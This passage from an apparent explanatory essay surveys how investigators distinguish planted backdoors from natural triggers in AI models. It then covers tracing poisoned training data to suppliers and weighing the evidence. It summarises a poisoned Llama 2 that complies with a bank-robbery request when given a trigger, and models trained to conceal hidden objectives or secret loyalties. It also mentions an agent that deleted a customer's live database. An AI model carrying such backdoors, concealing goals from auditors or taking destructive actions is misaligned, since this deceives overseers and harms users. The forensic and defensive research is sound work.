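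The figure of 315 depends on what counts as a trigger. The researchers accepted natural triggers as large as the planted ones they imitated, and one type of planted trigger replaces half of the picture. Half a picture of an aeroplane can, unsurprisingly, make a model answer "aeroplane". The researchers also searched systematically, with access to the weights, so people might not come across these triggers in ordinary use. The triggers that consist of only a small patch or a single word are harder to dismiss.

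The main cause seems to be the training data. The researchers built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs but the same training data. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

One kind of trigger, a slight warping of the whole image, was rare in clean models. Even the best warps the researchers could find worked only 32% of the time on average in 20 CIFAR-10 models, while the other ten kinds of trigger averaged from 58% to almost 100%. A warp that worked nearly every time would be harder to explain as natural, though an unusual camera lens or a faulty image-processing script might also produce one.

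### Clean models that look poisoned

Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural vulnerabilities. They looked for them among the clean models that the TrojAI teams had most often misjudged. For each round of the competition, they counted how many teams' best detectors had classified each clean model correctly. A model became a "natural vulnerability candidate" if no more than half had done so.

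Of the 1,730 clean models in the twelve rounds, 126 (about 7%) were candidates, meaning that at least half of the teams got them wrong. A second team's opinion would therefore often not have corrected the mistake. Candidates made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three.

The researchers then compared the candidates' settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size. Three patterns emerged:

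- Candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it more robust.
- In some rounds, many candidates came from the same one or two datasets. Half of those in round 5 came from a collection of grocery and gourmet food reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.
- Many had unusual errors at the end of training, though these were not consistently higher or lower than in other clean models.

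None of the patterns appeared in every round, and the detectors classified many models with the same settings correctly. The researchers also tested many settings separately, using a threshold that about one in 20 would pass by chance. They warn that these settings may not have caused the mistakes, and that nobody has established whether the candidates contain real vulnerabilities. The food reviews, for example, may create weaknesses in a model, or they may be so unlike the other datasets that the detectors work poorly on them.

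The second round shows that the number of false alarms is a poor measure of how many natural vulnerabilities there are. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in that round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Yet only 2 of the 72 clean test models were candidates in Reese and colleagues' count. The best detectors had apparently learned not to raise false alarms over most natural triggers.

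Reese and colleagues also looked for vulnerabilities directly, by searching for patches that would cause consistent mistakes in the clean and poisoned models from round 11, which recognised traffic signs. Small patches on the signs were sometimes much more successful on the poisoned models, but the search had often rediscovered the planted trigger. With those patches excluded, results for the clean and poisoned models looked much alike. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

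That is good evidence about round 11, but using 80% as a general rule would be risky. Tao and colleagues' natural patch worked on about 94% of images in a different collection. The TrojAI organisers also designed their triggers to be reliable, and a real attacker might accept a less reliable trigger.

In a third approach, Reese and colleagues measure vulnerability without searching for triggers. They give the example of a model that identifies buildings in satellite images and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. It might mistake a military base with a pitch for a school, and an adversary who noticed could build a pitch on purpose. The researchers measure such a weakness by how much a feature changes the error rate for one type of building:

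effect = P(error | z, y) − P(error | z′, y)

Here y is the true type of building, and z and z′ are two values of an incidental feature, such as the time of day. This comparison was applied to a model trained on satellite images from more than 200 countries. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning was very different from the rate at other times, with an absolute z-score of about 14.

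The researchers call this work exploratory. They picked the largest difference among many possible time windows, which exaggerates it, although chance alone is very unlikely to produce a z-score of 14. They also assumed that the incidental features are independent of one another. If the morning images came mostly from certain countries, the cause could be the country rather than the hour. They have not yet tested whether models with higher vulnerability scores cause more false alarms.

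### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish sabotage from weaknesses that arise because two classes look alike. They argue that the distinction matters because nobody should blame a model's developer for such a weakness, and because users may be able to work around it but should not use a sabotaged model.

Liu and colleagues' method, EX-RAY, starts with a trigger that another scanner has found. Suppose a patch makes a model mistake hummingbirds for juncos, another kind of bird. EX-RAY identifies the internal features the model uses to distinguish hummingbirds from juncos, and then the features that change when the patch is added to a picture of a hummingbird. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. Liu and colleagues found such a patch in a clean ImageNet model. It resembled a junco's eyes and beak and fooled the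 model on 78% of hummingbird pictures.

The table shows how the method performed on the TrojAI training models. Each cell gives the figure for the original scanner first, then the figure for the scanner with EX-RAY added. The percentages come from Liu and colleagues' counts.

| Round and planted trigger | Poisoned models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2, coloured shape | 92% → 72% | 39% → 3% |
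| 2, image filter | 94% → 74% | 53% → 6% |
| 3, coloured shape | 93% → 79% | 41% → 9% |
| 3, image filter | 85% → 59% | 66% → 8% |
| 4, coloured shape | 96% → 73% | 70% → 11% |
| 4, image filter | 92% → 67% | 75% → 9% |

False alarms fell sharply, but the method also dismissed a good number of planted triggers as natural. The researchers had set the original scanner to find as many triggers as possible, which is partly why its false alarm rates are so high. They also entered a tuned version in the competition, where the organisers kept the answers secret. It scored about 0.9 in all three rounds, on the scale where 0.5 is chance. The competition was a much fairer test than any of the outbreak tools has had.

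Two of the errors are easy to understand. In one clean model, two traffic signs were so similar that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The trigger the method found did not resemble either sign, so the method classified it as planted. In a poisoned model, the planted trigger was a red shape, and one of the two signs happened to have a red border while the other had a white one, so the method classified the trigger as a natural difference. Liu and colleagues also tested a model they trained specifically to defeat the method. In the hardest usable version of this test, the method still flagged the poisoned model, but it also flagged 65% of the clean ones.

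How a model responds to repair may be another clue. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned models to resist the triggers a scanner had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Tao and colleagues found that some methods for removing planted backdoors hardly affected natural ones. They think this is because natural triggers use features the model also needs for its normal work. But ten models are too few to support a test of origin, and a planted trigger that used ordinary features might be equally hard to remove.

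The biggest gap in all this work is that the studies did not include a separate group of models with triggers that somebody had introduced by mistake. The clean models had natural triggers, such as a beak or a road sign's symbol, and the poisoned ones had triggers that researchers had inserted. EX-RAY's result for the skin classifier might even depend on which images the investigator supplied. If many of the benign examples included coloured patches, the method would probably treat the patch as one of the features that distinguish benign lesions from malignant ones, and so as natural. If none did, the patch would look foreign to both classes, and the method would probably classify it as planted.

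The method tests whether a trigger is part of what the model is supposed to recognise. A stray mark from a hospital scanner is not, and neither is a saboteur's mark. Even with a perfect detector of inserted features, the investigator would still have to find out who inserted them and why.

A developer can repair the model without knowing whether someone planted the weakness deliberately. Accusing someone requires evidence of a plan, and a weakness that works equally well whoever caused it is not such evidence.

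### Language models

There is much less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural triggers in them, and their own chapter on the subject covers only clean and deliberately poisoned models. They measured attention, which is how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. One poisoned version of Llama 2 refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the request ended with the trigger, a plant's name. The model gave the trigger a large share of its attention. In a second experiment, one version of Gemma 2 had the trigger "thick" and another had "seriously". Each gave its own trigger more attention than the other models did.

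The evidence is thin, because the first experiment compares one request with and without the trigger, and the second uses five prompts for each trigger. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance. A model would presumably attend to any word that strongly affected its answer, whether or not someone had planted the connection. Reese and colleagues present the work as a first step towards studying natural triggers.

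Two studies of the Gaperon model family address more directly whether planting leaves a distinctive mark inside a model. Gaperon's developers deliberately planted a harmless trigger during training, a short Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. The two lists shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of different heads in both lists together. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over existing machinery instead of creating its own.

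*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds more separation. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the trigger's signal passes through the middle of the network in a form that the model's normal language processing does not interfere with. Both findings can hold because the same components can carry different signals. But neither study compares the planted trigger with an accidental one. An accidental trigger might also share some heads and take a separate route, so it is too early to treat either pattern as a sign of planting.

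*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for language models that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce memorised training examples, looks for recurring pieces of text, and tests which of them act as triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. The models tested had up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

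The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from zero to about 25%. The rate could be higher for models with accidental triggers. A model may memorise a licence notice or an advertisement because innocent web pages repeat it thousands of times, and that text could then set off a particular response. Researchers would need to test the scanner on clean models with known accidental triggers to find out whether it mistakes them for planted backdoors.

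## Tracing the behaviour to its data and supplier

An investigator with both the model and its training data can trace a harmful output back to the examples that caused it. Researchers call this data attribution. Suppose a bank's chatbot keeps recommending a fraudulent investment. The investigator might use experiments to trace the recommendation to 200 sample conversations in one training file, but would then need records to identify the person or company that supplied the file.

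### Training the model again

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to remove the suspect examples, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. If D is the full training set and S is the suspect part of it, then:

effect of S = P(behaviour after training on D) − P(behaviour after training on D without S)

If the chatbot recommends the investment in 40% of relevant conversations, and a version trained without the 200 examples does so in 1%, the examples raised the rate by 39 percentage points.

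A developer can change the suspect data and keep everything else the same, which gives stronger evidence of cause than investigators can usually get in an outbreak. In Kosovo, investigators compared households with and without rodent droppings, but they could not repeat the winter of 1999 without the mice. The households with droppings may also have differed in other ways, such as being poorer.

The test still needs controls. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently, and the investigator should train several on each version of the data. Removing data can also change the balance of what remains. If a developer removed all 8,973 images with coloured patches from the skin archive, the share of benign images would fall from 88.5% to about 80.5%, and the new classifier would probably label more lesions malignant even if the patches had never mattered.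 To control for this, the developer can train another classifier after removing 8,973 benign images without patches instead. If that classifier still depends on patches, but the one trained without the patched images does not, the patched images are the cause.

Removing one file at a time can also miss a file that teaches the behaviour. If two files each contain enough examples to teach it, the behaviour will remain when either one is removed, so the investigator also has to remove both together. Conversely, the behaviour may disappear when a developer retrains without an honest supplier's data, because harmless data can contribute to a harmful effect, as Clarke and colleagues found.

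Retraining a large model is expensive, and there are too many combinations of examples to try them all, since even 100 files can be combined in more than 10³⁰ ways. Researchers have therefore developed faster methods for finding suspect examples, which an investigator can then check by retraining.

### From one wrong answer to a group of examples

An older technique, the influence function, estimates how much a model's answer would change if one training example were removed. It works poorly for data poisoning, because poisoned examples act as a group and each has little effect alone. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Poison Forensics* on a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. Fewer than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found fewer than 69% of the poisoned examples. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on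 four graphics processors.

Their own method, the first of its kind for neural networks, looks for groups. It starts with an input that the model got wrong. It estimates how each training example affects the model's weights, and divides the examples into two groups with different effects. It then makes the model "forget" one group through further training, until the model gives every possible answer the same probability on those examples. This is a cheap approximation to retraining without them. The method sets the group aside as innocent if

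ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after forgetting a group of examples. The loss ℓ is lower when the model is more confident in y. A group is therefore innocent if the model is at least as confident in y after forgetting it. The method sets innocent groups aside, divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until it finds no more innocent groups.

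Shan and colleagues tested the method on image and malware classifiers that they had poisoned in six ways, using 1,000 wrong answers for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.8% to 99.9% of the poisoned examples. In one test, where the trigger was a pair of glasses in photographs of faces, the method missed 2.9% of the poisoned photographs. The missed photographs mostly contributed little to the backdoor. When the researchers repeated the attack without them, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

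Even a very accurate method can flag innocent people's data. The simple CIFAR-10 backdoor used about 5,000 poisoned images, and the results imply that the method also flagged roughly 25 clean ones. Those errors matter far more to the contributors who supplied the clean images than to a developer who wants to repair the model. Shan and colleagues stress that a tracing tool needs high precision because its mistakes could lead to false accusations.

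They also tested whether the method would wrongly attribute other errors to poisoning. If forgetting either group weakens the wrong answer, the method classifies the error as not caused by any particular part of the data. It did so correctly for all 2,000 inputs that the researchers had manipulated to fool clean models, and for all 500 ordinary mistakes.

This is encouraging, but the ordinary mistakes were a random selection of a classifier's errors, whereas a training artifact such as the skin classifier's reliance on patches is caused by one group of examples. If the classifier called a melanoma benign because of a patch, the method would probably trace the error to the benign images with patches and report them as poisoned. It can identify errors that depend on a particular group of examples, but both sabotage and accidents can produce such errors.

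Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that Poison Forensics works less well than in its original tests when the training data is unbalanced. The skin archive is unbalanced, as are many other real collections.

### Tracing in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, whose method had almost perfect precision on planted examples, also tested it on plain factual errors. The method gives each training example a signature with two parts. One is the model's internal state just before it begins to answer, and the other is the direction in which that state would have to change to produce the answer. The harmful output gets a signature too, and the method ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match it:

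score = cos(h(training example), h(harmful output))

Here h is the signature, and the cosine is 1 when two signatures point in the same direction.

The researchers mixed planted examples into ordinary instructions for three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and others taught it a backdoor. Two further sets contained factual errors. One replaced silver with sodium, and the other replaced Canada with Korea. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked examples came from the planted set, as a range across the three models.

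| What the researchers planted | Share of the dataset | Influence function | *Where Did It Go Wrong?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 6% to 23% | 98% to 100% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 3% to 5% | almost 100% |
| Silver becomes sodium | 10% | 35% to 43% | 94% to 98% |
| Canada becomes Korea | 10% | 28% to 39% | 88% to 92% |

For the backdoor, the influence function did no better than picking examples at random, which would be right 5% of the time. The newer method did well on all four tasks. It can also highlight individual words, and in one case it traced a wrong answer about silver to the symbol "Na" in the training examples.

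That versatility is useful to developers, who want to remove bad data whatever its origin. But it also means that a high score is not evidence of sabotage, because the method finds a wrong chemical symbol whether someone planted it or typed it by mistake.

The fine-tuning sets in these tests had only 1,000 to 5,000 examples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that suggest the next lines of code while a programmer types. An attacker can poison such a tool so that it suggests insecure code in certain situations. These tests used far more data and far fewer poisoned examples, in most cases 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones.

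CodeTracer starts with an insecure code suggestion that a user has reported. A separate language model describes what makes the code unsafe. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each file does the same unsafe thing. Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. CodeTracer still worked with 8 million clean files.

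In one test, the method wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean.

CodeTracer also doesn't test whether a file influenced the model. It looks for files that resemble the harmful output, so it can flag insecure code written by honest programmers. When Gao and colleagues removed all the flagged files together, the attacks succeeded in at most 3% of tests, so the flagged files must have included most of those responsible. To clear the 40 clean files, an investigator would have to test smaller groups or find out where each file came from.

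The study assumes that the cause is a backdoor and that users report suggestions honestly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other things, such as unbalanced data, can cause bad suggestions, but they left those cases out. They recommend that a person review reports, because someone could invent an incident to direct suspicion at an innocent supplier.

Nearly all the evidence about tracing comes from poison that researchers planted themselves, because they need to know the right answer to measure accuracy, and real training collections do not come with one. Planted examples usually share one pattern and one purpose, which makes them easier to find as a group. A real fault may instead come from thousands of slightly misleading pages by unconnected people, and a method that ranks examples will still put something at the top of its list.

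### Finding a behaviour nobody has reported

These tracing methods need a harmful output to start from. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a problem without one. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

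According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The paper's method, which looks for differences in how strongly models favour particular words, later picked out "chocolate" and other words connected with the hidden beliefs.

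The exercise suggests that access matters a lot, but there were only four teams. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and some training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped them.

A larger study suggests it may have been the data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They gave an AI agent different tools for finding the behaviour, and counted an investigation as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which works without access to the weights, had another model write varied texts for the target model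 to continue. With this tool, the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time.

Tools that examine the model's internals helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference for similar models that had learned from example conversations. None of the agent's tools gave it access to the training data. Having the weights does not seem to be enough by itself, though the comparison with Anthropic's exercise is only suggestive because the models and investigators differ.

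In both studies, researchers had planted something in every model, and the AuditBench agent was told to identify the planted behaviour. Neither study measured how often an investigator would mistake an accidental quirk for a planted one.

### From the data to a supplier

After tracing the behaviour of the bank's chatbot to the 200 conversations, the investigator has to find out how they got into the training set. This depends on provenance, the record of where the data came from and who handled it. Some data passes through several suppliers. For example, the bank's developer may have bought the file from a broker, who hired a labelling firm, which paid freelancers to write the conversations.

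Staeves and colleagues list records an investigator can look for at each stage. Buying data may leave records of applications, price negotiations and payments. Labelling work may leave advertisements for workers and records in the software they shared. Version histories and backups can show what a file contained on a given date, and developers sometimes keep partly processed copies of the data.

Comparing the broker's copy of the file with the developer's can narrow down where the 200 conversations were added. If the broker's copy contains them, they entered the file before the developer received it. If it doesn't, somebody may have added them on the developer's servers, or one of the developer's scripts may have mixed in another file by mistake. This comparison is more useful than studying the conversations themselves because it can rule out whole groups of people at once.

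Contracts and labelling instructions can again change who appears responsible. The freelancers may have recommended the investment because their instructions used it as an example. In that case, the error, if it was one, was made by whoever wrote the instructions. An investigator who had stopped at the freelancers' accounts would have blamed the freelancers for following instructions.

Tracing data to an account may not identify the person who supplied it, because several people may share the account or somebody may have stolen its password. Shan and colleagues write that a developer can assign responsibility to a supplier only if the records attached to the data are accurate and hard to tamper with, and they consider ensuring this an unsolved problem. They also want a person to confirm any finding before anyone acts on it.

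Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that developers hash and sign their datasets as well as their models, and record which data went into which version. These records are much more convincing if the developer made them before the incident. It is harder to move evidence between organisations, such as the provider and the financial firm in their invented case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify this kind of custody as one of the least developed parts of the field.

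In federated learning, the data and its supplier are more closely connected. Many participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each sends a central server only the changes to the model that its own data produced. Jia and colleagues developed a method that traces a wrong answer directly to the participants responsible, but Gao and colleagues point out that such methods typically need the developer to have stored information from training. A hospital identified this way may itself have been attacked or may have a badly adjusted scanner.

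### The anthrax letters

Biologists have also had to go from identifying a source to identifying the person responsible. Castro and De Ungria (2022), in *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems*, explain that epidemiologists look for the source of a disease to stop it spreading, while microbial forensic investigators look for it to identify and prosecute whoever is responsible. Forensic evidence must therefore also stand up in court.

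The best-known case began in autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI later asked for an independent review of its science. The resulting report, the US National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from.

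The science had narrowed the search considerably. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981 and which laboratories around the world later shared. When scientists grew the spores, mutations made some colonies look different from the rest. The FBI collected Ames samples from laboratories and tested them for four of these mutations. The results were consistent with the spores having come from a flask called RMR-1029 at a US Army laboratory in Maryland.

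But the National Research Council found the link weaker than the Department of Justice had stated. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The instructions for submitting samples were also too imprecise to ensure that every laboratory prepared them the same way. The flask was not the immediate source of the powder either, so if the spores did descend from it, someone must have grown them from a sample.

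Each of these problems can also occur with training data. An investigator may find that a poisoned file and a supplier's archive contain the same unusual mistakes. The file may have come from the archive, but both may contain text copied from the same web page, or two labelling teams may have misread the same instruction. Even if the file did come from the archive, someone other than the supplier may have altered it afterwards.

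The letters also show how an unusual feature can suggest a purpose that nobody had. The powders contained a lot of silicon, but it was inside the spores' coats. Silicon added to make the spores spread more easily would have been on the surface, and the council found no evidence that anyone had added it for that purpose. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how skilled the attacker was.

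The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, after more than 10,000 interviews, 80 searches and 5,750 grand jury subpoenas. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army laboratory, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no criminal court tested the evidence, and the council took no position on his guilt.

The letters were clearly an attack, because someone had put anthrax in envelopes and addressed them, so the scientists needed genetics only to trace the anthrax to its source. An investigator whose dataset looks poisoned usually lacks such clear evidence of intent, and has to establish both the intent and the source.

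Castro and De Ungria also describe a 1994 criminal case in Louisiana in which genetic evidence was more decisive. A doctor was accused of injecting a former girlfriend with blood from a patient who had HIV. Analysts at two laboratories independently compared the viruses without knowing whose samples they were testing. The woman's virus was closely related to the patient's, and the doctor was the only connection between the woman and the patient. A court convicted the doctor of attempted second-degree murder.

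The genetic match was strong evidence because so few people could have carried the virus from one person to the other. Similarly, tracing data to a folder is stronger evidence when few employees could open it. Investigators of AI models could also copy the laboratories' precautions by having two teams trace the data without knowing which supplier is suspected.

### What the supplier meant

Even complete provenance may leave the intent unclear, since the same file could have been produced innocently or maliciously. Suppose a model answers that silver is sodium, and an investigator traces the error to a freelancer who wrote 100 chemistry questions. If the freelancer made the same mistake in work for other customers, it was probably a misunderstanding. That becomes less likely if they got silver right everywhere else, but a faulty template could still explain the error, so the investigator would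 want to see earlier drafts and any messages about the work.

A supplier may also be unable to see the problem. In subliminal learning, which researchers reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method. Where the effect does occur, a company could unknowingly pass on a fault by selling data generated by a faulty model. To accuse that company of poisoning, an investigator would need evidence that it knew about the trait, such as an internal message or test results from the model that generated the data.

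## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

Messages that show what a supplier knew are often missing, and an investigator then has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a test that flags a model as poisoned. How much a flag means depends on the base rate, which is how common poisoning is among such models before anyone runs the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(poisoned | flagged) = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

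Here b is the base rate, s is the share of poisoned models the test flags, and f is the share of clean models it flags.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 suspect models, 1% are poisoned, and the test flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 poisoned models and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged models are poisoned. If 20% of the suspect models were poisoned instead, the same test would flag 1,800 poisoned models and 800 clean ones, so about 69% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

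The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag is nine times as likely for a poisoned model as for a clean one (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of poisoning by nine. The odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99 in the first case and from 1:4 to 9:4 in the second. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is a property of the test, so the starting odds have to come from another source.

The assumed false alarm rate of 10% may be too low for models that people already suspect. Researchers usually measure false alarms on ordinary clean models, and even there about 7% of TrojAI's clean models misled at least half of the teams. People suspect a model because it has done something strange, so many of the clean models under suspicion probably have accidental triggers, which a trigger detector may well flag. If the test flagged half of these clean models, only about 2% of flagged models would be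 poisoned at a base rate of 1%, and about 31% at a base rate of 20%.

### What incident databases count as intentional

Nobody has measured the base rate of poisoning among misbehaving models, though some public incident databases record intent. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms involving AI, lists 416 intentional incidents (42%), 560 unintentional ones and 12 others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which draws on the same database, puts the intentional share at about half.

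Neither figure is a base rate for poisoning. Both sources classify an incident as intentional if the harm is presented as an expected outcome of pursuing some goal. A scam that uses a fake video of a celebrity meets that definition, although nobody has tampered with the model. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 988 incidents, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is to generate deepfake videos.

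The database also records when each incident occurred, and places only 22 of the 988 before deployment. That figure isn't a count of poisoned models either, because it can include innocent coding errors and leave out a model that someone poisoned during training if the harm appeared only after release.

A language model assigns these labels from reports that people submit voluntarily. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the initiative acknowledges on another page, *How is AI harming us?*, that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

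The pattern is very different for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as deleting files or sending payments. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reported incidents. Of the 72 with real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In one, the company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, which the agent's development work and the customer's website both used.

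A hostile person was behind at least 42% of incidents in one source and 14% in the other. Much of the difference probably arises because the database includes incidents in which people use a working AI system to harm others, while Wang and colleagues study agents that take harmful actions themselves. Neither source measures how often somebody planted a fault through training data.

The underlying reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records and found two more that conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

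Unrecognised attacks distort the count more systematically. A database that classifies incidents as they were reported will list an undetected attack as an accident, just as the Oregon salad bar attack would have stayed in the records as a natural outbreak if nobody had talked. Suppose 1,000 harmful faults include 50 that people planted, and investigators recognise only 10 of those. The records would show a base rate of 1% instead of 5%. An investigator who trusted the 1% figure would be slower to recognise the next attack, which would keep the recorded rate low.

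The error can also go the other way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That reasoning works for the number of attacks but not for their share, which will be too high in the database if companies keep quiet about embarrassing bugs while attacks make the news. An investigator can therefore report the result for several base rates. A range of 8% to 69% is not very satisfying, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed base rate.

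### Clues that share a cause

Investigators usually have several clues, but they should multiply the likelihood ratios together only if the clues are independent. In the case of the chatbot that recommends a fraudulent investment, suppose the 200 suspect conversations all contain the same odd phrase, a detector flags the model, and data attribution ranks those conversations at the top. Suppose also that each clue is three times as likely if somebody poisoned the model as if nobody did. If the three clues were independent, together they would multiply the odds of poisoning by 27 and raise its probability from 1% to about 21%.

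But all three clues may follow from the fact that the file contains 200 nearly identical conversations. A freelancer who innocently reused a template could have produced them. In that case the three clues together are worth about as much as one, and the probability rises only to about 3%. The correct rule for two clues, A and B, is:

P(A and B | poisoned) / P(A and B | innocent) = [P(A | poisoned) / P(A | innocent)] × [P(B | A, poisoned) / P(B | A, innocent)]

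The last fraction measures how much B adds once the investigator knows A. If the repeated phrase would set off the detector no matter who wrote it, this fraction is 1 and the detector's alarm adds nothing. Scoring sheets that add up points lack this correction, which is why one fact about Kosovo's medical history received 6 points out of 19.

A clue adds more to the case for poisoning if its innocent explanations differ from those of the other clues. For example, an edit log might show that someone replaced the file after the final review, which a reused template would not explain. The replacement may have its own innocent explanation, but both explanations would then have to be true for this to be an accident.

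Contextual evidence, such as a supplier's grudge against the bank, needs particular care. Pilch, Pomper and colleagues (2020), in *A Guide to Investigating Outbreak Origins*, list four facts that support a laboratory origin for COVID-19. Laboratories have accidents, a laboratory near the first known cases had reported safety lapses, it studied related viruses, and a virus studied there could have escaped in several well-documented ways. They then show that very similar facts support an allegation they consider questionable, that Lyme disease came from the Plum Island animal disease laboratory, near the Connecticut town where the disease emerged in 1975. In both cases, these facts make an escape possible but don't show that one happened.

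Suppose investigators would find a supplier with a grudge against the developer in 60% of poisoning cases and 30% of innocent ones. Grudges would turn up in innocent cases because large datasets have many suppliers, and some will have quarrelled with the developer. Finding such a supplier would double the odds of poisoning, raising a probability of 1% to about 2%, or 20% to 33%. The grudge is relevant context, but it does not show that the supplier touched the file.

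It can also lead investigators to search that supplier's data more closely than anyone else's. They will then find more oddities there even if the supplier is innocent. To know whether the oddities mean anything, they need to search data from some other suppliers just as thoroughly.

### What each investigator can claim

The strength of a finding also depends on what the investigator could examine. In the invented case of the assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product, Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the model's provider white-box access, the financial firm grey-box access and the regulator black-box access. They grade the three investigators' conclusions as high, medium and low confidence respectively.

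| Investigator | What they can examine | What they find | What they still cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (white-box) | Weights, training data and training settings | Certain training examples are linked to the steering (high confidence) | What the person who wrote the examples intended |
| Firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, the document store and records of the assistant's actions | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured (medium) | Whether the training data caused the steering |
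| Regulator (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | The assistant behaves harmfully in a systematic way (low) | Whether the cause is in the model or in its input |

The three grades are a useful starting point, but they describe access better than certainty. A regulator with authentic transcripts can be almost sure that the assistant steered clients, while a provider with every file may only be guessing at a contributor's motive. Grading each claim is therefore better than grading each investigator. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do something like this in the firm's final report, where they separately grade the training data, the route through the deployed system and the behaviour that outsiders observed. They treat data attribution and similar techniques as indicators, not automatic proof, and have not yet tested their workflow on a body of real investigations. Their provider reports with high confidence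 that the examples were "poisoned", but that word assumes intent, which white-box access alone cannot show.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the most durable and often most informative evidence, such as the weights and training data, usually stays with the provider, while the people who notice the harm first may see only outputs. The provider is not neutral, because it may prefer to blame an outside attacker rather than its own careless checks, just as the firm may prefer to blame the model rather than its own settings.

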